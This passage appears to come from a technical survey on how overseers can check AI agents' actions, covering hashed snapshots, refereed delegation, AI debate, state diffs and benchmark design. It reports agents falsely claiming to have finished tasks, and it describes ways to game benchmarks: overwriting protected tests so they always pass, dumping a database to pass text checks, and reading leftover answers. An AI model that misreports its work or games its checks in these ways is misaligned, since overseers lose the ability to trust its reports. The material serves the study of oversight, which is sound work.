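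A version check can't distinguish important changes from harmless ones. Zheng and colleagues give the example of an agent that wants to release a dataset after it has passed validation. The dataset's version number goes up if a later validation fails, which should stop the release, but it also goes up if someone updates the audit record, which leaves the release safe. In their database tests, the version check allowed no unsafe writes under the conditions they had declared, but it blocked 80% of the writes that would have been safe despite a change. That percentage depends on the mix of changes in the test.

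The alternative to a version check is to check the condition itself, such as "the dataset has passed validation", at the moment of writing. This blocked no safe writes and allowed no unsafe ones under the declared conditions. But when the researchers added five hazards that the conditions didn't mention, all five got through. A version check is therefore safer when nobody is sure which facts matter, although on a busy system many approvals will expire before anyone can use them.

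The version number must come from the system's record of what the agent read. When Zheng and colleagues relied on the number the language model wrote in its request, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes. Some models often wrote a different number from the one they had read, which sometimes happened to match the new version.

Many websites offer no version check to an agent that clicks through their pages. A page can change while the model is deciding what to do, and the click then lands on the changed page. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) proposes checking for relevant changes immediately before each click. This leaves much less time for an unnoticed change, but the page can still change between the check and the click.

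## Checking one step against a hashed snapshot

A snapshot of a server can hold many gigabytes, far more than a person or a language model can read before judging one step. A checker can still verify a step without reading the whole snapshot if the step is mechanical, meaning that a written rule determines its result. The checker needs a 32-byte hash of the snapshot, the few pieces of data that the step touches, and short evidence that those pieces are genuine.

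### Merkle trees

A hash function turns data of any length into a short, fixed-length value called a hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 32 bytes. The same data always gives the same hash, and nobody knows how to find two different inputs with the same SHA-256 hash. Someone who has kept the hash of a snapshot can therefore confirm that a copy is genuine by hashing the copy and comparing the two hashes, but they need the whole copy to do this, even if only one file matters.

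A Merkle tree makes it possible to confirm one piece at a time. A program splits the data into blocks, hashes each block, and then hashes the hashes in pairs until a single hash, the root, is left. With four blocks, the tree looks like this:

```
root = H(h12, h34)
├── h12 = H(h1, h2)
│   ├── h1 = H(block 1)
│   └── h2 = H(block 2)
└── h34 = H(h3, h4)
    ├── h3 = H(block 3)
    └── h4 = H(block 4)
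```

Suppose a checker has only the root and needs block 3. Whoever stores the data sends block 3 with `h4` and `h12`. The checker computes `h3` from the block, `h34` from `h3` and `h4`, and the root from `h12` and `h34`. If the result matches the root it already had, the block is genuine.

The evidence for one block consists of one hash per level of the tree. A snapshot with 1,048,576 blocks of 4 kilobytes each is about 4 gigabytes. Its tree has 20 levels, so 20 hashes, or 640 bytes, are enough to verify one block. Doubling the snapshot's size adds one hash.

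The same hashes also let the checker verify a change. After confirming the old block 3, it substitutes the new version and repeats the calculation with the same `h4` and `h12`. This gives the root of a snapshot in which only block 3 has changed. If that root matches the root of the actual post-state, the step changed no other block. In a snapshot of 1,048,576 blocks, the checker can confirm that the other 1,048,575 are unchanged without reading any of them. A shell command normally gives no assurance of this frame condition.

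Git identifies a version of a project in a similar way. A commit's identifier is a hash that depends on the hash of the top folder, which depends on the hashes of the files and folders inside it. The identifier does not cover any environment state outside the commit's files.

### Memory checking

In *Checking the correctness of memories*, Blum, Evans and colleagues (1991) studied how to check programs that alter their environment. Their checker has a small reliable memory, while the data sits in a large unreliable memory that an adversary may control. The checker passes each store or retrieve request to the large memory and must detect a wrong answer with high probability.

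The reliable memory can hold the root of a Merkle tree. The checker verifies every block it reads against this root and computes a new root after every write. This also catches outdated data. Suppose an account balance falls from 100 to 20, and the storage later returns the old block with 100. A digital signature on that block would still be valid, but the block fails the check against the current root because the root changed when the balance did.

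The evidence grows slowly with the size of the memory. Boyle, Komargodski and Vafa proved in *Memory Checking Requires Logarithmic Overhead* that this growth can't be avoided in general.

### Refereed delegation

In memory checking, the checker does the computing itself and delegates only the storage. It may not have time to run a computation of a billion steps. In *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (2011), Canetti, Riva and Rothblum showed how a weak client can give the whole computation to several servers and still find the correct answer if at least one server is honest. They built a prototype for Windows programs and ran it on commercial cloud services. The journal version, *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), gave the method its name.

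If the servers report the same result, the client accepts it. If two servers disagree, the client acts as a referee. Nehab and Teixeira (2022), in *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments*, describe the procedure for a computer whose complete state, including its memory and drives, has a Merkle root:

1. Both servers start from the same root and report different roots for the final state.
2. The referee asks each server for the root halfway through the run. If the two answers match, the servers first disagree in the second half. If not, they already disagree in the first half.
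3. The referee halves the disputed stretch again and again until one step is left. The servers agree on the root before this step and disagree on the root after it.
4. One server sends a log of everything the step read or wrote. Each entry contains the location, the value and the hashes that prove it.
5. The referee carries out the step itself, using the values in the log, and computes the new root. If this matches the server's claim, that server wins. Otherwise the other one does.

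Finding the disputed step among a million takes about 20 rounds. The referee exchanges only hashes until it reaches that step, and then handles the few memory cells the step touched. It learns nothing directly about the other 999,999 steps. But the servers agree on the state before the disputed step and not on the state after it, and a deterministic rule allows only one state after it, so at least one server made a false claim.

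Nehab and Teixeira tested a version for many participants on a program that calculated the electricity bills of 100 households. The program ran under Linux, unpacked the meter readings, checked their signatures and loaded them into a database, which took 10,248,000,888 instructions in all. One honest participant faced 300 dishonest ones, some of whom altered a household's data just after the signature check, which changed what every household owed. The honest participant won, and the tournament took 128 minutes on one large machine.

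With so many participants, a dishonest one can pretend to support the correct result and then lose the dispute on purpose. To prevent this, each participant first commits to the root of a second Merkle tree, whose leaves are the hashes of the computer's state at successive points in the run. Anyone who later gives a different hash for one of these points contradicts their commitment. Hashing the state after each of the ten billion instructions would have been far too slow, so the participants began with one hash for every 16.8 million instructions and added more only where they disagreed. Even so, a run took 250 seconds instead of 109.

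A checker could therefore verify an agent's entire command. Running `python3 setup.py` may involve billions of instructions and thousands of files, but a referee would need to examine only one instruction. However, the command has to run inside a computer whose starting state is completely known, and that state doesn't include a remote service's reply. The servers could treat a recorded reply as an input, but no one could tell from the hashes whether the recording was accurate.

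An overseer with a snapshot and enough computing power can run the command again and compare the results, so it doesn't need a referee. Refereed delegation is useful when the overseer doesn't have enough computing power to do that.

### Getting two computers to agree exactly

The halving procedure fails if two honest servers can get different results, because it would then find a disagreement where nobody had cheated. Ordinary programs can give different results if they read the clock or use random numbers. Neural networks can also differ because computers round the result of each addition, which makes the order of additions matter. In a common number format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Graphics processors split long sums among many parallel units, and different processor models split them differently, so their results can differ slightly,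 and even the smallest difference produces an entirely different hash.

Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, adapted refereed delegation to neural networks and wrote a library that fixes the order of additions. The referee finds the first training step at which two servers diverge, then finds the single operation within that step where they diverge, such as one matrix multiplication. Checking that operation takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

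Fixing the order slows the servers. A one-billion-parameter version of the language model Llama took 58% longer to run on one type of processor and 218% longer on an older type with less memory. The library worked only on single processors and with one number format, but developers usually train large models on many processors at once.

With such a library, a referee could also check that an agent's action came from a particular model and prompt. This would expose a provider that had substituted a cheaper model, but it wouldn't show that the action was sensible.

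If all the servers are dishonest, the referee may accept a wrong result. The servers may all report the same wrong result, so that no dispute arises, or the winner of a dispute may have made an error that nobody challenged. Arun and colleagues therefore want servers that are unlikely to collude or to share a fault, such as one in a data centre they all use. A single server could instead prove cryptographically that it ran a program correctly, but producing the proof takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as running the program.

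### Debate with human judgement as a step

An overseer of AI wants to check reasoning as well as instructions, but no written rule determines whether an argument is sound. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018 that two AI models could debate an answer in front of a human judge. Their theory allowed the honest model unlimited computing power, which no real model has. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes debates that the honest model can win with about as much work as solving the problem itself, while the judge, or verifier, does much less. The method is called doubly efficient because it limits the work of both the honest model and the judge.

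One of their protocols is very close to refereed delegation. One model, the proposer, claims that following a set of instructions leads to a certain result, and describes what the state should be halfway through. A second model, the critic, chooses the half that contains the error. They repeat this on the chosen half until a single step is left, and the verifier checks it. The protocol uses no hashes, so the verifier has to read every halfway state in full, which would be about 80 gigabytes for a 4-gigabyte state and a million steps.

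A second protocol avoids this reading. The proposer writes down every step, the critic points to one it considers wrong, and the verifier reads only the parts of the record that step depends on. To stop a model from adjusting its account during the debate, the verifier can question separate copies that can't communicate, which in practice means asking the same model again without the earlier messages.

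A step may also be a question to an oracle, a source of answers whose inner workings nobody can inspect. In this theory, the oracle stands mainly for human judgement. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. One instruction is to leave out studies with clear methodological flaws. The proposer excludes a study and estimates that 75% of people would agree that it has such a flaw. If the critic objects, the verifier asks human raters only whether that study has such a flaw. The proposer wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75%.

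During training, people answer only the disputed question, because the models predict what people would say about all the others. After training, the models still debate, but no person takes part, and the proposer's answer stands unless the critic finds a fault.

The number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the work, but it can be large. It depends on *K*, which measures how sensitive the final result is to the individual judgements. If the probability of a "yes" shifts by at most *δ* for every question, the probability of the final result shifts by less than *K* × *δ*. The verifier needs a number of judgements proportional to *K*². For *K* = 1, the constants in the paper's protocol give about 20 million judgements of the disputed question. The researchers' computer-checked version of the proof uses different constants. A practical system would have to use far fewer judgements,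 with a weaker guarantee.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also count search results and replies from online services as possible oracle answers, which seems to suit agents. But their oracle's answers depend only on the text of the question, and the verifier can ask as often as it likes. A live account meets neither condition, so each question would have to name a particular snapshot, and the verifier would have to send its requests to a replica.

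### Flaws that are too hard to find

The critic can point to the wrong step only if it can find that step. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano described the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a dishonest model might quickly produce an argument whose flaw an honest model would need an impractical amount of time to find. The 2023 debates avoid this problem by covering only work that a patient person could in principle check from beginning to end. In 2025, the same three researchers published prover-estimator debate, a protocol meant to prevent such obfuscation.

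In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) question debate's use of two models. Debate assumes that the models are equally capable and that one of them is truthful, but both assumptions may be false. Chen, Kalai and Xi instead use a single model, the prover, and a verifier that spot-checks its oracle answers. Earlier work had shown that spot-checking can't work for every computation. If one wrong answer is enough to change the result, the verifier has to check every answer.

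Their main method therefore requires a robust computation, whose result stays the same if a small share of the answers is wrong. Suppose that share is 1%. A prover that falsifies fewer answers can't change the result. If it falsifies more, a verifier that checks 300 answers at random will find a false one about 95% of the time, whether there are ten thousand answers or ten million. In the full protocols, later questions may depend on earlier answers, so the prover has to commit to its answers before it learns which ones the verifier will inspect.

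The paper considers robustness a natural assumption for human judgement, since people make mistakes and a result that depends on every answer wouldn't mean much. Asking several people and taking the majority view can also create robustness. The assumption fits an agent's work on shared state less well. If an agent makes 1,000 decisions about which files to delete and gets one wrong, it was right 99.9% of the time, but the file may still be lost.

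Chen, Kalai and Xi offer a second method, which needs only one query, for oracles with a particular algebraic structure. Any database can be converted into an oracle of this kind. The method would let a verifier confirm a long computation on a company's records, for example, without reading them.

### Correct execution of the wrong step

In the timeout example, one agent changed the loader to return milliseconds, and another wrote a download client that multiplied the loader's number by 1,000. A checker with the Merkle root of the repository at each stage could verify that the second agent started from the agreed version, that the edit inserted exactly the stated line, and that no other file changed. It could verify the first agent's edit and the combination of the two in the same way. All these checks would pass, and the client would still wait 8 hours and 20 minutes. Refereed delegation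 wouldn't help either, because two honest servers would agree on every hash.

The rule for carrying out an edit is to write the given text to the given file. The hashes don't show whether the text belongs there. A new root shows that the repository has changed, but not whether the change matters. The hashes help only a checker that already has a question about the repository. For example, if a checker suspects the loader, it can request the loader's current code and use a few hashes to confirm that the code is genuine.

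A debate could include the question "Is it right to multiply by 1,000 here?" as a step for human raters. If their instructions let them see only the subtask's description and the client's code, they might well say yes, and the proposer would win even if the critic knew about the new loader. The raters could see the mistake if the instructions also required the loader's current code. Whoever writes the instructions therefore has to know the read set of each judgement, just as they would for an ordinary local check.

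Part of the purpose can be checked mechanically if someone writes it as a test. Running a test on the combined repository is an ordinary computation, so a referee can check the reported result however long the run was. But a referee would also correctly confirm that the second agent's own test passed, even though that test never called the real loader.

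## Checking what a step changed

Hashes can confirm that a step changed one block and nothing else, but they don't show what the change was. A diff compares snapshots taken before and after the step and lists every change in the state they cover, including changes that nobody asked for or that the agent didn't mention.

An agent's own account is weaker evidence, because the agent may have overlooked something or made something up. Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026) describe a run from *Agent-Diff*, a benchmark for agents that use office software, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 had to create a hub, or shared collection, and add files to it. It tried the wrong part of the service and received empty replies. It then reported that it had created the hub, added eight files and verified the result, although it had created no hub. In another run, GPT-OSS-120B planned to delete an old calendar but never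 did, and still reported that every task was complete.

Pysklo and colleagues had a language model check 3,955 runs by nine models for errors. It found an invented result, action or other fact in 36.8% of them. The figure depends on that model's judgement, but comparing the two false reports above with a diff would reveal that both are false.

### Agent-Diff and the closed-world rule

Agent-Diff tests agents on replicas of four services: Box for files, Slack for messages, Linear for project management, and Google Calendar. Each replica stores its data in tables, with one record per file, message or event. A program copies the tables before the agent starts and again after it finishes. If *T*₀ is a table before the run and *T*₁ is the same table afterwards, the diff has three parts:

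- added = *T*₁ ∖ *T*₀ (records in the new table but not the old one)
- deleted = *T*₀ ∖ *T*₁ (records in the old table but not the new one)
- modified = {(*x*, *x′*) : key(*x*) = key(*x′*) and *x* ≠ *x′*}

Here *x* is a record in the old table and *x′* is a record in the new one. The key is an identifier that stays the same when the rest of the record changes. Without it, a program couldn't distinguish an edited event from one event that was deleted and another that was added. The first two formulas also have to match records by key, or every edit would count as an addition and a deletion as well.

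Each task comes with assertions that specify the expected changes: the type of change, the table, conditions on the record's fields, and how many records should match. Under the closed-world rule, the task fails unless every change in the diff matches an assertion or affects only fields on a short ignore list, such as the time of the last update. A checker using this rule compares the records to see whether a step changed anything else, whereas the frame rule lets it infer that nothing else changed.

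The following example adapts one of the benchmark's calendar tasks, about an astronomy club. The subtask is "Set the location of the watch party to Hillcrest Observatory Field". Its assertion is:

```
type of change   modified
table            events
where            title = "Perseid Meteor Shower Watch Party"
                 location = "Hillcrest Observatory Field"
count            1
ignore           time of last update
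```

Suppose the agent sets the location but also moves a second event. The diff contains no added or deleted events and two modified ones:

| Event | Field | Before | After | Explained by the assertion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perseid Meteor Shower Watch Party | Location | (empty) | Hillcrest Observatory Field | Yes |
| Telescope Alignment Ceremony | Start | 20:00 | 21:00 | No |

The task fails because nothing explains the new start time. The agent could truthfully report "I've set the location", and a checker who looked only at the watch party would find the right location.

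### What the benchmark found

A run is clean if its diff contains no unexplained change. To pass, it must be clean and satisfy every assertion. Pysklo and colleagues also calculate a score with partial credit:

score = clean × number of assertions satisfied

Here "clean" is either 1 or 0, so the calendar run above scores 0. The run in which GPT-OSS-120B didn't delete the calendar scored 87.5% but didn't pass.

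The benchmark has 224 tasks, about a quarter for each service. Each task needs between 1 and 24 requests to the service, 5.3 on average. Nine models attempted every task three times without documentation. DeepSeek-V3.2 did best, with an overall score of 88.1 out of 100 and 76% of tasks passed. Llama 4 Scout came last, with a score of 38.0 and 29% passed. Most of the models were inexpensive, so these results don't show what the strongest models could do.

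A run with an unexplained change scores zero however much of the task it completed, but Pysklo and colleagues don't report how many runs failed for this reason. Their list of 31 error types has no separate category for changes to unrelated records. The closest category covers agents that alter text they should have preserved or add embellishments. It is therefore unclear how often the closed-world rule caught something that a simpler check would have missed. Scoring the same runs with and without the rule would measure this.

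### Using the rule outside a benchmark

The rule requires someone to list the expected changes. For Agent-Diff, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro wrote the tasks and assertions, and people reviewed them. An overseer can't describe the final state of a long project this way, but can often do so for a small subtask. "Set the location of the watch party" implies one changed field, but "Fix the crash on the login page" is harder because many different edits could be right. If the overseer lists only the files the agent may change, a wrong edit inside those files would satisfy the rule.

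Dividing a task also exposes changes that a diff of the whole task would omit. For example, an agent may create a temporary folder in one step and delete it in a later one. The diff of the first step includes the folder, so that step's assertions have to allow it.

The diff also has to contain only the agent's changes. Agent-Diff ensures this by giving every run its own copy of the database. On a live calendar, a colleague might add an event while the agent is working, and the rule would fail a correct step. Automatic rules in the environment cause a similar problem. On the ServiceNow platform described earlier, assigning a piece of equipment can lower an employee's clearance. The diff would include the new clearance, but an overseer would need a log of which user or rule made each change to know where it came from. The overseer would also have to decide whether the agent should have foreseen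 the change.

The list of ignored fields needs care too, because the rule doesn't protect any field on it. A task's author might ignore the last-update time because it changes constantly. This is harmless in most calendars, but a program that deletes records older than a year might rely on that time.

### Checking only the target state

A simpler method is to compare the resulting state with the desired one. Some checks look at only a few facts, such as the location of the watch party, and miss every other change. Others compare the whole state. In an example from Microsoft, a hotel guest asks for a quiet room. The test hashes the resulting database and compares the hash with that of a database in which the request is on the booking. An unwanted change anywhere in the database gives a different hash.

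An unrelated change to the database would fail the hash comparison that Yao and colleagues use in τ-bench, the customer service benchmark, although Pysklo and colleagues write that the benchmark checks only the target state and not whether the agent changed something unrelated. A diff still has practical advantages. It identifies the change that caused the mismatch, and its assertions can leave some details open, such as the exact wording of a message, whereas a hash comparison accepts only one final state.

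Comparing states can also produce false passes. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks and 6% of its shop tasks. In the tasks it passes, the customer asks for something the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, so the correct outcome is an unchanged database. An agent based on GPT-4o passed only 35% of the airline tasks.

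In *WorkBench* (2024), a benchmark of office tasks, 122 of the 690 tasks also need no action, for example because the condition for scheduling a meeting isn't met. One agent got 77% of these right but only 2% of the tasks that needed an action. The best agent got 75% and 36%, respectively. A score that combines the two kinds of task can make an agent look more capable than it is.

These results count against the claim in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) that τ-bench's database comparison captures whether the agent understood the task. An unchanged database is the right result when a customer asks for a forbidden change, but it doesn't show whether the agent looked up the rules or failed to act. Agent-Diff's closed-world rule would have the same weakness, because an idle agent's empty diff satisfies it when a task has no expected changes.

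For an overseer, leaving the ticket alone is still the right outcome. But the customer also needs an explanation, which appears in the agent's reply rather than in the database, so the reply needs its own check. In Microsoft's example, a language model judges whether the agent said that the quiet room depends on availability. An agent can more easily pass a simple text search, whether by accident or on purpose. Zhu and colleagues point out that the checks for 2% of the airline tasks and 3.6% of the shop tasks in τ-bench search the reply for a piece of database text. An agent could pass these tasks by printing the entire database.

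Zhu and colleagues recommend that a comparison of states accept every successful outcome, include parts of the state that should stay the same, and use a target complex enough that a trivial change can't reach it. One check in CVE-Bench, a test of whether agents can attack websites, looked for the command SLEEP in a database log. Agents could pass by putting the word anywhere in a query, even if the database never ran the command. This flaw inflated the measured performance by 32.5%.

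### Describing changes on a screen

Some agents work by clicking and typing in ordinary programs, where a checker may have no tables to compare. It can compare screenshots instead, but two screenshots can differ in thousands of pixels that have nothing to do with the task. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Agents for Computer Use*, had a model turn each pair of screenshots into short statements of what changed. The researchers, at Simular Research, used the statements to choose the best of several attempts at the same task:

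1. Before each click, the system saves a screenshot and marks where the click will land.
2. Three seconds after the click, it saves another screenshot and an enlarged view of the area around the pointer. The delay gives pages time to load.
3. A model receives the action and the images, and states what changed.
4. A second model reads the statements from all the attempts, along with each attempt's first and last screenshots, and chooses one attempt.

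This can expose a failed click on a "Save" button even if the agent believes that it saved the file. The researchers tested the method on OSWorld, a set of tasks in ordinary desktop programs. They ran ten attempts per task with GPT-5 Mini and changed only the material that the choosing model received:

| Material for the choosing model | Tasks completed by the chosen attempt |
|---|---|
| Screenshots only | 56.0% |
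| Summary of the attempt in 3 to 6 sentences | 55.0% |
| A caption for each screenshot | 56.8% |
| Statements of what changed | 60.2% |

A single attempt succeeded 49.8% of the time on average. Statements of change raised this by 10.4 percentage points, 3.4 points more than the next best material did. The captions also described every screenshot, so the gain suggests that comparing two states helps more than describing each one separately.

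A separate test with GPT-5 covered 159 tasks that each had at least one successful and one failed attempt. The choosing model picked a successful attempt 78.4% of the time according to OSWorld's automatic checks. People then reviewed the apparent mistakes and found that many were valid solutions the checks hadn't recognised, which raised the figure to 92.8%.

In eight of the twelve remaining failures, the model that wrote the statements had misread the screen, for example by missing a minus sign. In the other four, an agent working on the screen did not recognise a separate coding agent's changes and overwrote them. The model that chose among attempts preferred these to successful ones in which the coding agent did everything in one step, because their many clicks had produced more statements.

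A diff of database records avoids both problems, since it copies values exactly and includes changes that never appear on the screen. Statements about screenshots are useful when database records aren't available, but they can't support a closed-world rule, because a setting on a page the agent never opened could have changed without appearing in any image.

Choosing between attempts also requires running them all from the same starting point. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues warn that attempts in separate virtual machines can still interfere with each other if they use the same mailbox or shopping cart.

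### What a diff leaves out

A complete and accurate diff can still lead a checker to accept a harmful step. In the timeout example, suppose that agent B's download client is already in the repository and works correctly. Agent A then changes the loader to return milliseconds. The diff of A's step contains one line:

```
loader    - return settings.timeout
          + return settings.timeout * 1000
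```

The closed-world rule accepts this change because A's description specified it exactly. But the client reads what A wrote, and it now waits 8 hours and 20 minutes. The diff doesn't show this damage because it lists only what a step wrote, and the client's file hasn't changed.

The checker can start from the diff and search the repository for every use of the loader, which would find the client. This search works when one file mentions another by name. It can miss a program in a different repository that runs the same loader, or one that builds the function's name at runtime.

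A diff also omits changes outside the snapshot. Pysklo and colleagues left notifications, usage statistics and temporary storage out of their replicas because agents can't see them and the tasks don't depend on them. That is reasonable for a benchmark, but on a real calendar, moving an event may send an email to every guest, and the diff would show only the new time.

Some harmful steps change nothing in the environment, so a diff of its state before and after the step is empty. For example, an agent could read a private appointment and mention it in a reply to someone else. Detecting this requires a record of what the agent read and a check of what it sent. A diff also misses anything that a step changes and then changes back. If an agent makes a confidential file public for a minute and then restores the original setting, the snapshots before and after are the same, although someone may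 have downloaded the file in between.

The same diff can be right or wrong depending on what the user wanted. The new start time of the telescope ceremony might be a mistake, or the user might have asked for it in an earlier conversation. Assertions reflect the user's wishes only as well as whoever wrote them understood those wishes. Showing the diff to an agent doesn't solve this, since Claude Code accepted harmful changes in three of the YoloFS projects even though it could see them.

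### Regression tests

Regression tests, which developers rerun after a change to check existing behaviour, can reveal some of the damage that a diff doesn't show. If a test passed before a step and fails after it, the step has probably broken something, even if the code it tests is in an unchanged file. The checker also needs results from before the step, because without them it might attribute existing failures to the agent.

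To catch the timeout error, a test can set the timeout to 30 seconds, run the client with the real loader and check that the client would wait 30,000 milliseconds. This test passes before A's change and fails afterwards, when the result is 30,000,000. B's original test would miss the error because it never calls the real loader.

Tests can also accept wrong code. Zhu and colleagues cite research which found that agents could pass the tests without a correct fix on 5.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents fix real software bugs. Recalculating the results would have changed 24% of the top 50 places on its public ranking. In KernelBench, which tests programs for graphics processors, the checks varied the numbers in the input but not the size or arrangement of the data, so they overestimated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points.

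An agent with access to the tests might change them. SWE-Lancer, another programming benchmark, kept its tests in a password-protected archive. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent could list the archive's contents and overwrite them without the password. It could replace each test with one that always passes and score 100% without doing any of the tasks. A diff that included the archive would have exposed the replacement. A checker can therefore use a diff to confirm that a step didn't change the tests, and run the tests to look for damage in files that the diff doesn't list.

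### Tests that depend on one another

Developers usually intend each test to work on its own, like a context-free subtask, but one test may leave behind state that affects another. A test whose result depends on which tests ran before it is called order-dependent.

Researchers call a test a victim if it passes alone but fails after another test, the polluter. A third test, the cleaner, may undo the polluter's change. *On the Use of Mutation in Injecting Test Order-Dependency* (2021) gives an example from a Java library for web requests. The polluter stores an object for making connections in a variable that all the tests share. The cleaner empties the variable again. The victim's result depends on which of them ran before it:

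| Tests run, in order | Result of the victim |
|---|---|
| Victim | Passes |
| Polluter, victim | Fails |
| Polluter, cleaner, victim | Passes |

Victims are the most common order-dependent tests, according to *Reduction of Test Re-runs by Prioritizing Potential Order Dependent Flaky Tests* (2025). A brittle test is the opposite, since it fails alone and passes only after another test has prepared the state. *Detecting and Evaluating Order-Dependent Flaky Tests in JavaScript* (2025) found a brittle test in a library for testing web pages. It passes only if another test has already put the word "hi" on a page.

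A fixed test order hides dependencies between tests but doesn't remove them. *An Empirical Study of Flaky Tests in Python* (2021) points out that adding or removing a test can still break others. Suppose an agent adds a correct feature, along with a test that changes a setting and doesn't restore it. A later test unrelated to the feature now fails. Because the diff contains only the feature and its new test, the checker may conclude that the feature is faulty.

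Rerunning the failed test alone, from a fresh copy of the new state, can correct this mistake. If the test passes, the agent's feature may be fine, and the checker can look for a polluter among the earlier tests. With 500 tests, up to 499 could be responsible, and sometimes the test fails only after a particular combination of them has run.

Leftover state can also make wrong work pass, and rerunning only the failures won't reveal that. KernelBench left correct answers in GPU memory, where an agent's program could read them instead of computing its own. Zhu and colleagues recommend clearing all old data before each task. Starting every test from a fresh snapshot would do the same for a test suite, although brittle tests would fail until someone added the missing setup. Milestones in SWE-Milestone have an average of 6,218 tests that should keep passing, so if each fresh start took one second,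 the restarts would add about 1 hour and 44 minutes to every check.

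## Passing the complete state from step to step

If a subtask's description contains the entire environment state, earlier steps can affect the subtask only through that description. The subtask is then context-free again, even in the middle of a long task. This is possible when the state is small enough to copy into every description, like the positions of the pieces in a puzzle. In experiments with language models, the method succeeded for a million steps in a row on one puzzle but failed on another that takes fewer than 200 steps.

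### A million moves without an error

In the Towers of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *D* disks takes 2^*D* − 1 moves, or 1,048,575 for 20 disks. Language models that write out the whole solution at once usually succeed with up to five or six disks and almost always fail with more.

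Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, built a system called MAKER that uses separate model calls for every move. Each call receives a strategy, the current positions and the previous move. It returns the next move and the new positions, which a program copies into the next call. With four disks, the second call would look like this:

```
given       strategy for an even number of disks
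            previous move   disk 1, from peg 0 to peg 1
            positions       peg 0: 4, 3, 2    peg 1: 1    peg 2: empty

returned    move            disk 2, from peg 0 to peg 2
            positions       peg 0: 4, 3       peg 1: 1    peg 2: 2
```

The usual strategy for the Tower of Hanoi with an even number of disks alternates between moving the smallest disk to the next peg and making the only legal move that doesn't involve it. The disk positions alone don't show which kind of move comes next, so the state also has to include the previous move, but nothing from before it.

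A short program can solve the puzzle, and language models can write that program. Meyerson and colleagues chose the puzzle to test whether models can carry out a known plan for a very long time, not whether they can find one.

### How voting removes rare errors

A model that gets 99.9% of moves right would still make about 1,000 errors in a million moves. MAKER therefore asks for each move several times and accepts an answer once it has *k* more votes than any other. Suppose each vote is right with probability *p*, and all the wrong votes go to the same wrong answer, which is the worst case. The right answer then wins with probability

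1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*) / *p*)^*k*)

The probability of an error-free run is this number raised to the power of the number of moves. For *p* = 0.999 and 20 disks, the formula gives:

| Required lead *k* | Chance of accepting a wrong move | Chance of an error-free run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | Practically zero |
| 2 | About 1 in a million | 35% |
| 3 | About 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

The required lead grows only logarithmically with the number of moves. Even a model that is wrong one time in ten would need a lead of 8 for a 90% chance of an error-free run.

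Voting helps only if the right answer is more likely than any wrong one. If *p* is 0.4 and the other votes all go to one wrong answer, the right answer wins 23% of the time when a lead of 3 votes is required and less than 2% of the time when a lead of 10 is required. The formula also assumes that errors are independent. In a preliminary test, Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on 10,000 randomly chosen moves and found no move that it got wrong both times.

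The method also depends on small steps, because two votes count as the same answer only if they match exactly. If each call had to produce 10,000 moves, a model with 99.9% accuracy per move would get the whole answer right about once in 22,000 attempts.

### The result and its cost

For the full run, Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small, inexpensive model, with a required lead of three. They discarded any answer that was misformatted or longer than 750 tokens (short pieces of text), because such answers often came from confused reasoning. Roughly one in 1,000 short answers was wrong, compared with roughly one in ten answers longer than about 700 tokens.

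Long answers were so rare that discarding them barely changed the average error rate. The filters did more to reduce errors that occurred together. If errors had been independent, the first two votes would both have been wrong on at most one or two moves. This happened much more often without the filters, so some moves were harder for the model than others, even in this uniform puzzle. One move needed 18 rounds of voting.

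MAKER made all 1,048,575 moves correctly. A lead of three requires at least three calls per move, or more than 3.1 million in total, and these calls accounted for nearly all the cost. The researchers estimated that GPT-4.1 mini saved thousands of dollars compared with the other commercial models they considered. A more expensive reasoning model would have cost more in total even if it never made an error, because it would still have needed over a million calls.

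### A few hard steps

*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) tested isolated steps on a second puzzle, Checkers Jumping. The board is a single row with *n* red checkers on the left, *n* blue ones on the right and an empty cell between them. The player has to swap the two colours. Checkers move only forward, either into an adjacent empty cell or by jumping over one checker of the other colour. The solution takes (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves, or 195 for *n* = 13.

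Each model call again received a strategy and the current board, and returned one move and the new board. With voting, o4-mini solved 76% of puzzles with *n* = 11, 16% with *n* = 12 and none with *n* = 13, although the solution is thousands of times shorter than MAKER's.

The difference comes from how the errors are distributed. In the Towers of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% on every move. In Checkers Jumping, it was close to zero on most moves, but from *n* = 12 it exceeded 50% on a few. The model tended to repeat the same mistake on these moves, so the wrong answer won the vote, and more votes would only have made this more certain.

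Most of the errors were in the new board, not in the choice of move. When a red checker joined a long row of other red checkers, o4-mini often wrote one "R" too few. The next call then received a board with 26 cells instead of 27. Because it received no earlier board, it could not detect the missing checker, and the error carried over into every later call. Pushkin and Abbé call this the no-recovery bottleneck.

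A program could have caught this mistake by counting the checkers, since a board with *n* = 13 must always have 13 of each colour and one empty cell. It could also have computed the new board from the chosen move. Pushkin and Abbé excluded such tools because they wanted to measure what the models could do on their own. They suggest that numbering the checkers, like the disks in the Towers of Hanoi, might also help, but they didn't test this.

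### Using context from neighbouring steps

Pushkin and Abbé's remedy, LEAD, lets the model consider a few moves together when a single move seems difficult:

1. The model answers the current step several times in isolation. If all the answers agree, LEAD accepts them.
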